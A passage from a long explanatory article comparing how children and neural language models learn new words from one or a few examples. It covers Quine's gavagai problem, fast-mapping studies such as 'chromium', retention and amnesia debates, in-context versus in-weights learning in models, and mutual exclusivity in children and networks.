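# Learning a new word from one or a few examples: neural language models compared with people

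## The problem of learning a word from one example

One-shot word learning means learning something usable about a word from a single example, while few-shot learning allows a few. People depend on learning words this way. Frank (2024), in *Word Learning*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, puts the vocabulary of a literate adult at 30,000 to 60,000 words, a total that children can reach only by learning at least a handful every day. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, also receive words absent from their training text, and researchers have asked whether they handle such words as people do. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as learning and what counts as a single example.

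Suppose a two-year-old sits on the kitchen floor with a cup, a spoon and a rubber gadget she has never seen, and her father says "Look, a dax!" ("Dax" is a nonce word, made up by experimenters so that no child could already know it.) The gadget is the obvious guess, but her father could also mean the colour of the cup, the handle of the spoon, or the noise the gadget makes when it falls over. Even if she picks the right object, she still has to work out what else the word applies to. It could be anything of that shape, anything made of rubber, any kitchen tool, or only this gadget. What she has seen and heard is consistent with all of these meanings.

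### Why the evidence does not settle the meaning

The best-known version of the problem comes from the American philosopher Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*. A linguist is studying an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation.

The linguist can rule out some rival translations by asking questions. Suppose the language has separate words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit". Listening alone cannot show which is which, because a speaker who uses one of them on a given occasion is not rejecting the other two. But the linguist can ask "Gavagai?" in front of a brown rabbit or a white dog and see whether people agree.

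Tests of that kind can't rule out some other translations. "Gavagai" might apply to brief time-slices of rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, to the single scattered mass that all rabbits make up, or to rabbithood. Wherever there is a rabbit there are all of these too, so speakers would accept or reject the word on exactly the same occasions whichever meaning it had. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit part. To ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?", the linguist must first have translated "same", and Quine argued that one can always adjust that translation to fit the one chosen for "gavagai".

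Quine's conclusion was stronger than psychologists need. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2007) says the argument is meant to show that there is no fact of the matter about whether the word refers to rabbits, slices or parts. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor disputed this with counterexamples, and Crispin Wright suggested a repair. Quine was also writing about translation between adults, and explicitly set language learning aside at that point in the book.

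Researchers who study children adopted the weaker claim, that what a learner observes fits many meanings. Frank asks how someone who sees a person point at a rabbit and say "rabbit" could know that the word does not mean "rabbit leg", "furry" or "undetached rabbit parts". This list mixes two kinds of rival meaning. A child can rule out "furry" after meeting a furry cat and hearing someone deny that it is a rabbit, but nothing the child could see would rule out "undetached rabbit parts". Nearly all word-learning experiments are about rival meanings that observation can rule out, such as whether a word refers to an object's shape or its material, but a learner who has seen only one example has not yet had the chance to rule out any of them.

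Since people usually guess well anyway, something other than the example must favour one guess. This is an inductive bias: whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the evidence equally well. Probability theory makes the point exactly. For two candidate meanings h₁ and h₂ and an observed scene d,

P(h₁ | d) / P(h₂ | d) = [P(d | h₁) / P(d | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)].

If the scene is equally likely under both meanings, the first factor on the right equals 1, and the learner's preference between the meanings stays the same.

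Quine accepted that children need something like this. Later in the same book he credits the child with a "prior tendency to weight qualitative differences unequally". Without it, rewarding a child a dozen times for saying "red" to red things would no more encourage her to say "red" to a thirteenth red thing than to a blue one. He explained that one could measure this tendency by rewarding "red" for crimson, discouraging it for yellow, and then showing the child pink and orange. If she says "red" to the pink and not to the orange, then crimson is closer to pink in what Quine called her quality space. In many experiments on children and on networks, researchers still teach a word on one thing, offer two others that each resemble it in a different way, and record which one gets the name. Quine also passed on a warning from the philosopher Donald Davidson that a long run of such tests might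 create the preferences it seems to uncover.

Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. Children might be born with constraints on what words can mean, a view that *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* traces back to Quine's problem. They might acquire the bias from earlier learning, using memory and attention that are not specific to language. Samuelson and McMurray, in *What does it take to learn a word?*, see recent work converging on such general processes. Or a child might reason about the speaker, asking what her father is likely to mean by a strange word at that moment. *Get Your Facts Right*, a study of how preschoolers extend names and facts, adds that a child may well use several of these at once, and that the same behaviour often has more than one explanation.

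### Selection, extension and retention

After saying a new word such as "dax" to a child, an experimenter can test three abilities. Referent selection is working out, in the moment, which object the word refers to. Extension is applying the word to things other than the one it was learned from. Retention is still knowing the word after a delay. Swingley (2010) remarks in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning* that young children's guesses are often surprisingly accurate, both for the thing the speaker means and for the whole category. This remark covers selection and extension, but not retention.

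McMurray, Horst and Samuelson (2012), in *Word learning emerges from the interaction of online referent selection*, criticize earlier accounts for assuming that finding a word's referent is the same as learning the word. They treat referent selection as happening in the moment, independently of long-term learning. There is good evidence for this distinction. In the experiments reported in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, two-year-olds were excellent at picking the right object for a new name but very poor at finding it again five minutes later.

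Kucker and Seidler (2022), in *The timescales of word learning in children with language delays*, gave all the tests to the same 114 children, aged 17 to 40 months. In the selection test, the experimenter set out two familiar objects and one unfamiliar one and asked, for example, "Can you get the cheem?" The retention test followed five minutes of colouring and used three objects that the child had already seen, so the child could not find the answer just by picking the new object. They counted only words for which the child had chosen correctly in the selection test. A separate retention test used words that the experimenter had taught directly, naming each object five times with no other objects in view. In the extension test, the experimenter held up an object, said "This is my zup" three times, and offered one object of the same shape and another of the same material. The table gives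 the results for two groups of 26 children matched on age. "Late talkers" are children in the bottom quarter for vocabulary.

| Test | Chance | Typical talkers | Late talkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting the object for a new word | 33% | 92% | 90% |
| Retaining that word after five minutes | 33% | 41% | 36% |
| Retaining a directly taught word, tested at once | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Extending a new word by shape | 50% | 68% | 63% |

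The 92% probably overstates what the children understood. When the experimenter asked the same typical talkers for something familiar, such as a shoe, they took the unfamiliar object 40% of the time, so part of their success with new words may come from attraction to new things. Their retention was barely above chance. Across all 114 children, the correlation between selection and later retention was 0.03, but a modest link could easily have gone undetected because selection scores were so close to the maximum and each child had so few trials. The extension test did not require memory, because the first zup stayed in view while the child chose.

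Researchers have used the term "fast mapping" in different ways. Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett introduced it in 1978, in a study that taught preschoolers the colour word "chromium". It means forming a first, partial link between a new word and a meaning after one or very few exposures, and *Fast mapping in hominids* uses it that way, with retention and generalisation as later steps. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* uses it to mean referent selection. In research on late talkers, as Kucker and Seidler point out, it has often meant a memory test after repeated naming. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether a group of children is good at fast mapping when they have tested different abilities.

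### How a language model gets a new word

A text-only model cannot see the object that a new word names. Its input is text, which a program first splits into tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words are broken into pieces, so "dax" might be split into "d" and "ax". The model has a fixed list of tokens and represents each one with a list of numbers called an embedding. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 50,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers.

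The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, where the representation of each token takes in information from the tokens before it. It then assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text. At each position, the training procedure computes the surprisal of the token that actually came next, −log P(next token | tokens so far), and slightly adjusts the network's stored numbers, its weights, to reduce that surprisal. The embeddings are among these weights. They start out random, and words that occur in similar surroundings develop similar embeddings, since similar numbers lead to similar predictions. For a text-only model, learning "dax" means getting better at predicting text that contains "dax". Tests with actual objects need a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together.

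The easiest way to give a model a new word is to put it in the prompt, for example by writing "A dax is a rubber tool for opening jars" and then asking a question about daxes. In this method, called in-context learning, the network builds a representation of the word from the surrounding text "on the fly without parameter updates" (*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, 2025). Because the weights don't change, the model retains nothing of the word once the sentence is removed from the prompt.

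Alternatively, researchers can add a new token to the model's vocabulary, freeze the rest of the network, and adjust only the new embedding until the example sentences become more probable. The new embedding remains available without the prompt, and the embeddings of other words don't change. This kind of learning is narrow, because it can only place the new word among distinctions the network already makes. A single sentence also provides very little information for fitting the embedding's 768 numbers, so many settings fit about equally well. Which one results depends on the starting values and how long the fitting runs, so these are also a source of inductive bias, partly set by the experimenter.

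The last option is to retrain the weights by continuing ordinary training on sentences that contain the new word. This is in-weights learning, which is how the model acquired the rest of its vocabulary. The changes to the weights persist, but one small update on one sentence has very little effect, and many large updates can damage abilities the network already had.

These options correspond to different tests on people. A model that answers questions about daxes with the definition still in its prompt is like the child who has the first zup in front of her: it may be selecting or extending, but it doesn't have to retain anything. Comparing its score with the toddlers' 41% retention after five minutes would overstate the model's ability, while comparing the effect of one weight update with their 92% at selection would understate it. Much of the disagreement about whether models learn words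 as children do comes from comparisons like these.

### What comes before the one example

People and language models both have experience with language before they encounter a new word. Frank (2026) estimates in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or about 2.4 to 24 million by their second birthday. Developers routinely train even open-source models on trillions of words.

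A learner's earlier experience affects what it can learn from a single example. Frank contrasts a toddler, who may have heard "book" thousands of times before saying it, with a preschooler who hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeats it the next day. The preschooler already knows other animal names, some grammar, and roughly what people talk about at zoos. The preference for shape also takes time to develop. According to Kucker and Seidler, children reliably extend new nouns by shape once they can say about 150 to 250 words, at around 20 months. So "one-shot" learning is the last step of a long process, and a learner may be quick at that step because of its earlier experience.

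The same goes for models, with the added difficulty that a made-up word may not be new to them. "DAX" is the name of the main German stock index, and "dax" has appeared in decades of psychology papers, so a model trained on a large part of the internet has very probably seen both. Models also have to acquire the ability to use a word from the prompt. Frank notes that in-context learning typically emerges only after training on vastly more data than any child receives.

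## What one exposure leaves behind: the "chromium" experiment

Much of the research on one-shot word learning goes back to *Acquiring a Single New Word* (Carey and Bartlett, 1978), a study of the limits of what a small child can pick up in passing. Carey and Bartlett arranged for each child to encounter "chromium" once, as a name for olive green, and waited at least a week before testing what the child remembered.

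Nineteen nursery-school children aged between three years and three years ten months took part. Ten could name nine or more colours, and the other nine could name four at most. The child's teacher introduced the word during a chore, such as setting up for snacks. The teacher took the child aside, mentioned two trays that differed only in colour, and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Nobody told the child that this was a lesson. Fetching the right tray is no evidence of learning, because "not the red one" left only one tray to bring.

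Seven to ten days later, a research assistant gave the child several tests, mixed in with tasks unrelated to colour. The child named some colours, including olive, and answered questions such as "Is purple a color?" and "Is cold a color?", including ones about "chromium" and the nonsense word "tearval". Then the assistant laid out nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Ten weeks after this round, the teacher used the word twice more, and about a week later the assistant repeated the tests.

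After the single exposure, eight children picked olive as the chromium one, and a ninth gave answers that suggested a confusion between olive and a similar colour. Carey and Bartlett counted all nine as correct, which makes 47%. Of 20 children who had never heard the word, 35% were correct by the same standard. Random guessing among nine colours would have produced far fewer correct answers. Olive apparently stood out, even though the experimenters had added maroon and purple to prevent this. With so few children, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference between the groups runs from roughly −18 to +43 percentage points, so the comparison can't show whether one exposure taught the colour to many children, a few or none. After the two extra encounters the score rose to 63%, which still fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

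What the children said is better evidence that they had learned something. When asked to name olive after a single exposure, one child said "crum". By the second round, five of the 19 had attempted the word or said something like "I forgot" or "that's a hard one", which no child in the comparison groups did. A child who says "I forgot" seems to know that olive has a name of its own. The test of which words are colours is harder to interpret. Eight children understood it after one exposure, and four of them accepted "chromium" as a colour and rejected "tearval". But a child who guessed on both words would give that pattern a quarter of the time, and the comparison groups did not take the test.

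By the end of the study, one child had learned everything, eight had learned nothing, and two more may have learned nothing. The others knew different parts of the word. One child got everything right after a single exposure, and ten weeks later used "chromium" as another word for "green". Children with large colour vocabularies did no better than children with small ones, though knowing at least one colour word may matter a great deal. Carey and Bartlett cite a dissertation by Mabel Rice, who taught "red" to 11 children who knew no colour words. The children needed 85 trials on average just to say "red" when she pointed at red things.

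Later retellings make the study sound more successful than it was. Vlach and Sandhofer (2012), in *Fast mapping across time*, write that most of the children tested had kept the link between "chromium" and olive green. Kucker and Samuelson (2010), in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*, write that most had linked it to some form of green. The original study reports nine of 19 children, compared with seven of 20 who had never heard the word. Swingley is closer to the original in saying that fewer than one child in ten appeared to have linked the word to its intended meaning.

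Carey herself claimed only that the children had partial knowledge of the word. Her retrospective, *Beyond Fast Mapping* (2010), pools this study with an earlier pilot and reports that over half the children had added "chromium" to their vocabulary after a few encounters, but only two of 34 had fully mapped it to olive. She and Bartlett were equally interested in the slow process that follows, which they called extended mapping. Most later researchers concentrated on the first encounter. According to Swingley, they taught words more explicitly, shortened or dropped the delay, gave the child only two options, and mostly used names for objects. These changes suited studies of how children guess a meaning, but they removed most of the test of memory.

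### How long children keep a new word

Heibeck and Markman (1987) used a similar procedure but tested children after ten minutes and added words for shapes and textures. *Young children retain fast mapped object labels* (Holland, Simpson and Riggs, 2015) gives Heibeck and Markman's retention rates as 72% for colour words and 82% for shape words. Retention of texture words was no better than chance.

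Holland and colleagues tested both short and long delays in one experiment with 354 three- and four-year-olds. Each child saw five objects, two familiar and three unfamiliar, and heard one new word, "koba". For some children it named an object ("Can you give me the blue koba?"), and for others it described a colour, shape or texture ("Can you give me the koba pen?" for a colour). The table shows how many of the children who picked the right object at first could still find it later. Chance is 33%.

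| What "koba" meant | After five minutes | After a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An object | 71% | 58% |
| A colour | 60% | 37% |
| A shape | 76% | 36% |
| A texture | 49% | 36% |

Carey and Bartlett had therefore picked a hard kind of word for a week-long test. Even the five-minute score for colours may overstate what children learned, because the same olive pen lay on the table at both sessions. A child could remember that "koba" went with the pen without having learned that it meant olive.

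The best-known evidence for long retention comes from Markson and Bloom (1997). They showed children and adults ten objects, six of them unfamiliar, and gave one piece of information about one object. Some people heard a name ("let's use the koba"), some heard a fact ("let's use the thing my uncle gave me"), and some saw the experimenter put a sticker on the object. A month later, both children and adults could still find the koba and the uncle's gift, but the children had forgotten where the sticker went. Because participants remembered the fact as well as the name, Markson and Bloom argued against a memory system dedicated to words.

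This argument covers only retention. Waxman and Booth (2000) replied that children extend a new noun to other things of the same kind, but don't extend a fact about one object, such as that it came from somebody's uncle. Kucker and Samuelson challenge the retention result itself. The koba was the only object with a name, so a child could pass the test by remembering only that one object had been singled out.

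Vlach and Sandhofer reran the naming task with as little help as possible. Fifty-four three-year-olds and 54 undergraduates measured six unfamiliar objects with things like pennies and string. During one measurement, the experimenter said "Let's measure the koba" once. A different experimenter tested them by putting all ten objects on the table and asking for the koba. Most of the children and nearly all the adults succeeded when tested immediately. Both groups did significantly worse after a week or a month, with most of the loss in the first week, as in ordinary forgetting.

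Vlach and Sandhofer attribute the disagreement to the help other experimenters gave children. Some had drawn special attention to the object, named it up to nine times, or asked the child to say the word. Even the children in Holland's experiment, 58% of whom remembered an object's name after a week, had some advantages. They had picked out the koba themselves, and at the test they chose from only three unfamiliar objects, while the children in Vlach and Sandhofer's experiment chose from six.

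Two-year-olds can forget much sooner. In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) asked them to pick out a new object by an unfamiliar name. They chose correctly 69% of the time, according to Kucker and Samuelson, but five minutes later they performed at chance. Even when Horst and Samuelson taught only one word, 12 of 20 children chose correctly at first, and only three of those 12 remembered it. Retention improved when the experimenter also named the object directly.

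Kucker and Samuelson then tested whether becoming familiar with the objects or the words beforehand would help children remember the names. They let some two-year-olds play with the unfamiliar objects for a minute or two before hearing any names, and let others hear the unfamiliar words by pressing buttons on a screen. Ten of the 13 children who had handled the objects and then chosen correctly remembered the name after five minutes, compared with six of 18 who had heard the words in advance. A preference for certain toys doesn't explain this, because ten of 14 children remembered when the experimenters used only the objects each child had liked least. The groups are small, but the results suggest that a two-year-old who has to take in a new object and a new name at once has trouble storing the link between them.

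Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave two-year-olds three seconds to work out which object a new word meant and point to it. At the end of the session, the children saw all the newly named objects together and could still find the one the experimenter asked for. Every object in that final array had been named, so the children couldn't succeed just by remembering which objects had names. Two-year-olds can therefore sometimes remember a new word for the length of a session, though this depends heavily on the procedure.

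### The dispute over adults with amnesia

If fast mapping were a separate kind of memory, it might survive brain damage that destroys other kinds. In the standard theory, the hippocampus stores new information quickly, and the neocortex gradually takes over. People with a damaged hippocampus have great trouble learning new facts. Sharon, Moscovitch and Gilboa (2011) reported that four such people could still learn the names of unfamiliar animals and fruits by fast mapping.

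*Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults* (Cooper, Greve and Henson, 2018) describes the experiment. In the fast-mapping condition, people saw each unfamiliar thing beside a familiar one and answered a yes-or-no question that used the new name, so they had to work out which of the two it meant. In the other condition, they saw the unfamiliar thing alone and tried to memorise its name. The patients did worse than healthy people after memorising, but just as well after fast mapping, both ten minutes and a week later. Healthy people, unlike the patients, remembered more after memorising than after fast mapping.

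Other laboratories mostly failed to replicate this result. Smith and colleagues (2014) tested seven patients in two experiments and found no benefit from fast mapping. Warren and Duff (2014) used a somewhat different procedure, and their four patients with severe amnesia scored at chance in both conditions. Merhav and colleagues (2014) did support the original result, but tested only three patients. Cooper and colleagues tested healthy adults on versions of the task that left out the familiar object, the need for inference, or both. These features were supposed to make fast mapping work, but removing either one improved memory, and removing both improved it most.

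The case for a separate route now rests largely on indirect measures. According to *Not all declarative memories are created equal*, a brain-imaging study of healthy adults, recalling fast-mapped names immediately engaged a network around the anterior temporal lobe, which usually supports long-established knowledge, and did not engage the hippocampus. But activity in the anterior temporal lobe during recall doesn't show that people could have learned the names without the hippocampus, which is why the evidence from patients matters so much. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2019) report in *Response to commentaries on our review of Fast Mapping in adults* that most of the researchers who commented on their review shared its scepticism. One commentary, *Fast Mapping Is a Laboratory Task, Not a Cognitive Capacity* (2019), blames the terminology, because the name of an experimental procedure had gradually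 become the name of a supposed ability. In *Why would a special FM process exist in adults*, O'Connor, Lindsay and colleagues doubt that even children have a special process.

### Fast and slow storage in networks

Language models have something like the standard theory's two stores, with the prompt as the fast one and the weights as the slow one. A little calculus shows why the weights have to change slowly. Suppose one training step on a sentence with the new word changes the weights from w to w − ηg_new. Here g_new is the gradient, the direction in which the surprisal of that sentence rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. The surprisal of an older sentence, with gradient g_old, then changes by approximately

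−η (g_old · g_new).

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, this number is positive, and the model gets worse at the older sentence. Smaller steps do less damage but also teach less, so the usual compromise is to take many of them and mix old material in with the new. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) gave a famous demonstration of the damage. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two, and it rapidly lost the sums it had learned first. (Fitting only a new word's embedding avoids the problem.)

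Early agents with simulated bodies learned all their words slowly. The agent in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017) needed thousands of episodes before it showed any sign of knowing a word, largely because it also had to learn to see and move. An agent that already knew two words learned more words notably faster, but it still stored them in its weights.

Three years later, *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020) described an agent that could use a name after a single exposure. The agent moved around a simulated room with three objects, and whenever it looked squarely at one of them, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". After at most 30 seconds, the program shuffled the positions of the objects and gave an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". Because the program also reassigned the names at random in every episode,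 storing the meaning of "dax" in the agent's weights would not help. The agent could succeed consistently only by remembering the names from the current episode.

Hill and colleagues gave the agent a separate memory. At every moment it stored an embedding of the current language as a key and an embedding of the current view as the value. When told "Pick up a dax", the agent formed a query, found the stored keys that matched it most closely, and retrieved the views paired with them. After a billion time steps of training, this agent picked the right object 98% of the time, where chance was 33%. An agent with an ordinary recurrent network, which compresses its past into one running summary, averaged 61% at best. A transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, also reached 98%, so the separate memory wasn't strictly necessary. But when the researchers cut the memory span from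 1,024 time steps to 100, the transformer fell to 73%, while the agent with the separate memory stayed at 98%. Without practice at reconstructing what they had seen and heard, both remained at chance.

The agent handled objects it had never seen almost perfectly, as long as it had trained on at least 20 others. It did worse when it had to pick up a different example of the kind of object it had heard named, succeeding about 55% of the time, but this rose to 88% after the researchers trained it on that task too. Its fast learning thus came from a huge amount of practice at problems of the same form. Names lasted for only one episode, so the experiment corresponds to Vlach and Sandhofer's immediate test. It did not test memory after a longer delay, such as the week in Carey and Bartlett's study of children.

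Hill's agent had to learn from context because its designers kept changing the names. Names in ordinary text aren't deliberately changed like this, yet language models trained on it also learn to use words from context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the features of training data that cause this. They trained small transformers on sequences of labelled handwritten characters. The network had to label the last character in each sequence. It could label a new character only by using the rest of the sequence, while for a familiar character that appeared nowhere else in the sequence, it had to rely on what its weights had stored during training.

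When characters appeared evenly across the training data, the networks stored the labels in their weights and didn't learn to use the context. In-context learning appeared when characters came in bursts, several times in one sequence, and when there were very many different characters, each rare. Usually a network that got better at one kind of learning got worse at the other. Networks could do both when the frequency of the r-th most common character was roughly proportional to 1/r, which is roughly how word frequencies fall off in natural language. Words in real text also come in bursts. For example, "ibex" turns up a dozen times in an article about ibexes and hardly anywhere else, so it helps a model to keep track of what a word has meant so far in the text.

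Where a model stores information also affects how it generalises. Suppose a learner sees a red circle and a red square, both called "dax", and a blue circle called "wug", and must then name a blue square. A learner who looks for a simple rule will notice that colour separates the names and answer "wug". A learner who compares whole examples will be torn between the two names, because the blue square shares its colour with the wug and its shape with one of the daxes. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used tests of this form. Small transformers mostly followed the rule when they had learned the examples in their weights, and mostly compared examples when they had them in context. Models trained on natural language tended to follow rules even in context, and larger ones did so more strongly.

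So a model may use a new word differently when it has learned the word through training than when it has read it in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented facts containing nonce words. A model that has read in its prompt that femps are bigger than glons can usually work out that glons are smaller than femps. After fine-tuning (further training of the weights) on the same statement, models often failed at such reversals. They did better when the researchers had a model infer the consequences in context and added those to the training text.

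In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study notes. When they trained it on a short passage and then tested it without the passage, it answered about a third of the questions correctly, hardly better than with no training. After reinforcement learning had taught it which kinds of notes helped, it trained on implications it had drawn from the passage and answered just under half correctly. But as the researchers trained the model on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

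## A new word and an unnamed object: mutual exclusivity

To learn a new word, a child has to work out which thing it names. If she can already name everything in view except one object, she will usually assume the new word names that object. Psychologists call this tendency mutual exclusivity. In the standard test, an experimenter puts a familiar object, such as a cup, next to one the child can't name, such as a whisk, and says "Show me the dax". Most children choose the whisk, even though "dax" could be another word for cup.

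Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel gave three-year-olds this test in 1988, and also ran it without the unfamiliar object. According to *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity in children's novel word learning*, children who heard a new word while seeing only a familiar object tended to take the word as the name of a part or property. Children looking at a fish took "dorsal fin" to mean the fin, while children looking at a lung, which they couldn't name, took "trachea" to mean the whole lung. Mutual exclusivity can therefore help children learn words for parts and colours as well as objects. It is only a preference, since children eventually learn that a Dalmatian is also a dog and a mammal.

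### How the effect grows

Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word-learning strategy*, filmed the eyes of 37 infants. One screen showed a car and another showed a phototube, an electronic part that the infants couldn't name. After three silent seconds, a recorded voice said something like "Look at that dax. Dax!" The 17-month-olds then looked at the phototube more than they had before, the 16-month-olds showed no clear change, and the 14-month-olds looked more at the car. Another group of 14-month-olds heard only "Look at that" and did not turn towards the car, so the new word had caused the shift. Each age group had only 10 to 16 infants. Still, even the youngest looked at the correct object when they heard "cup", "ball" or "car", which suggests that children learn their first words without mutual exclusivity.

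The effect keeps growing long after that. In *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect*, Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020) combined 146 results from 48 papers. In the standard test, typically developing children scored on average 1.37 standard deviations above chance, which is very large for a psychology experiment, and older children scored higher. Lewis and colleagues then tested 154 two- and three-year-olds on a tablet. The children touched the unfamiliar object 84% of the time when they heard an unfamiliar word. Those with larger vocabularies did better, and age made no detectable difference once the analysis included vocabulary.

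A child with a larger vocabulary may be more certain that the ball is called "ball", and therefore that "dax" means something else. To test this, Lewis and colleagues taught children a made-up name for an unfamiliar object, saying it once, twice or three times. They then used a second made-up name with another unfamiliar object in view. The more often children had heard the first name, the more often they gave the second name to the other object. In *Children's level of word knowledge predicts their exclusion of familiar objects*, Grassmann, Schulze and Tomasello (2015) likewise compared words that children could say with words they only understood. But in the tablet experiment, vocabulary also predicted success when both objects were new to the child, where knowing more everyday names gives no direct help. Perhaps children who know more words have also had more evidence that things usually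 go by one name.

Bilingual children have evidence against mutual exclusivity, because they hear the same animal called "dog" and "chien". Byers-Heinlein and Werker (2009), in *Monolingual, bilingual, trilingual*, tested infants of 17 and 18 months. Monolingual infants matched a new word to the unnamed object, bilingual infants did so less consistently, and trilingual infants did not. The number of languages predicted performance, but vocabulary size did not. Their follow-up, *Lexicon Structure and the Disambiguation of Novel Words*, examines the idea that bilingual children show the effect less consistently because they know many pairs of translations.

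There is still little evidence on how much weaker the effect is in multilingual children. In the analysis by Lewis and colleagues, the average effect across 12 results from multilingual children was 0.57 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 1.28). The difference from monolingual children of the same age narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *When Language Background Does Not Matter* reports that monolingual and bilingual children both use mutual exclusivity.

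### A rule about words or an inference about the speaker

In Markman's explanation, children start by assuming that each object has one name. The cup already has a name, so they conclude that "dax" must name something else. On this view, they don't have to think about the speaker.

Eve Clark and others proposed that children do think about the speaker. A child expects people around her to use the same words for the same things, and a different word to mean something different. She can reason that if her father had wanted the cup, he would have said "cup". Both this explanation and Markman's involve elimination: the dax is the cup or the whisk, it isn't the cup, so it is the whisk. They differ only in why the child rejects the cup.

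A simpler possibility is that children match new words to new things without rejecting anything. *Bootstrapping the early lexicon* points out that the usual test makes this hard to exclude, because the object without a name is almost always also the more novel one. Kucker and Seidler's toddlers, for example, often took the unfamiliar object even when the experimenter had asked for something familiar. Attraction to novelty can't be the whole explanation for older children, though. In the tablet experiment, when children heard a familiar word and saw a familiar object beside an unfamiliar one, they chose the familiar object 89% of the time. Markman, Wasow and Hansen (2003) removed the unfamiliar object. Young children with a bottle in view searched longer when asked to find "the press" than when asked for the bottle. They apparently rejected the bottle even though there was no new object to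 match the word to.

Halberda thought the odd behaviour of the 14-month-olds also pointed to elimination. A child who was just failing to match the new word with the new object should look back and forth between the objects. Looking at the car makes more sense if the child was checking whether it could be the dax and got no further. But 14-month-olds might look at a familiar object when they hear any name. Halberda suggested testing this by saying "Look at the ball" when only the car and the phototube were in view.

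Choosing between Markman's rule and Clark's inference is harder. Autistic children, who often have trouble working out what other people intend, can succeed at the task. This is some evidence against Clark's explanation, but the inference may be too simple to require much social skill. Lewis and colleagues could analyse autistic children only together with children who had other conditions, such as Down syndrome or hearing loss. The combined group did well, but somewhat less well than typically developing children of the same age. Both explanations can also account for the growth of the effect with experience, since children could be getting better at applying the rule or at understanding speakers.

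Whatever its source, mutual exclusivity affects which object people choose for a new word, but it does not necessarily improve their memory of the word. In *Where's the Advantage?* (Bredemann and Vlach, 2021), preschoolers and adults both used mutual exclusivity to choose an object, but neither group remembered words learned this way better than words they had worked out in other ways.

### Why ordinary networks do the opposite

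Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, tested networks on the simplest form of the problem. They made up 100 words and 100 objects, with exactly one word for each object. The network received a word and gave each object a probability of being the one it named. Gandhi and Lake trained it on 90 of the pairs and then presented the other ten words. The training pairs did not show which of the ten remaining objects a new word such as "dax" named, but a network that had learned that every object has one word would give all its probability to those ten. Gandhi and Lake therefore measured the total probability given to the ten objects, which would be 1 for such a network and about 0.1 for an untrained network, which spreads its probability evenly.

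Of over 400 trained networks with different designs and settings, nearly all scored below the untrained level, many close to zero. The networks gave the new word "dax" to objects that already had names. Training on thousands more pairs did not help, and networks designed for translation behaved the same way.

The arithmetic of training explains why. A network of this kind computes a score z for each object and converts the scores into probabilities:

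p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

After each example, training adjusts the network so as to move the score of object j in the direction of

y_j − p_j,

where y_j is 1 if j was the correct object and 0 if it wasn't. When the network trains on "cup", the cup's score rises and the score of every other object falls. A spoon also loses a little on that step, but it gains when its own turn comes. One of the ten held-out objects never gets a turn. Its y_j is always 0, so each step lowers its score further, until its probability is almost zero.

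This lesson also affects how the networks treat new words. Each object's score includes a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the input, and for the held-out objects that amount falls throughout training. Their scores are therefore already low when a network is given "dax", and the probability goes to objects that were often correct. Removing the fixed amount did not reliably restore mutual exclusivity, probably because training also gives the familiar objects large weights, so almost any input produces a high score for one of them. One setting, a penalty for being too confident, did prevent the decline, but it only kept the networks at the untrained level and made them less sure of the words they knew.

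This habit is a disadvantage wherever new things keep turning up. Gandhi and Lake trained an image classifier on photographs from 1,000 categories, in an order that made some categories much more common than others. After about 9,000 images, the classifier gave less than 5% of its probability to categories it hadn't seen, but more than 5% of the images came from new categories until it had seen about 111,000. People seem to rely on mutual exclusivity even when they work out made-up instructions. Networks can learn it if they are trained directly on such puzzles, but ordinary training taught these networks the reverse.

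### Making words compete

In *Deep daxes*, Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020) found two ways to restore the effect. Their networks represent each word and each object with 200 numbers. Training makes these numbers more similar for a matching word and object, and less similar for mismatched pairs, which the experimenter chooses how to form. When the network trains on the word "cup" and a cup, one method picks other objects at random and makes their numbers less similar to those of the word. Another picks other words at random and makes their numbers less similar to those of the cup.

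When the random picks are words, the words compete for each object. The made-up words were among the picks, so "dax" moved away from every familiar object, as mutual exclusivity requires, while nothing pushed it away from the object that had no name. The same process, with the roles of words and objects exchanged, made Gandhi and Lake's networks fail. In those networks, objects competed for each word, and an unnamed object lost every time.

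The other remedy leaves training alone and changes how the network chooses. The obvious method is to choose the object most similar to the word. Gulordava and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule to ask how likely a speaker would be to use the word for each object. If every object in the scene is equally likely to be the one the speaker means, then

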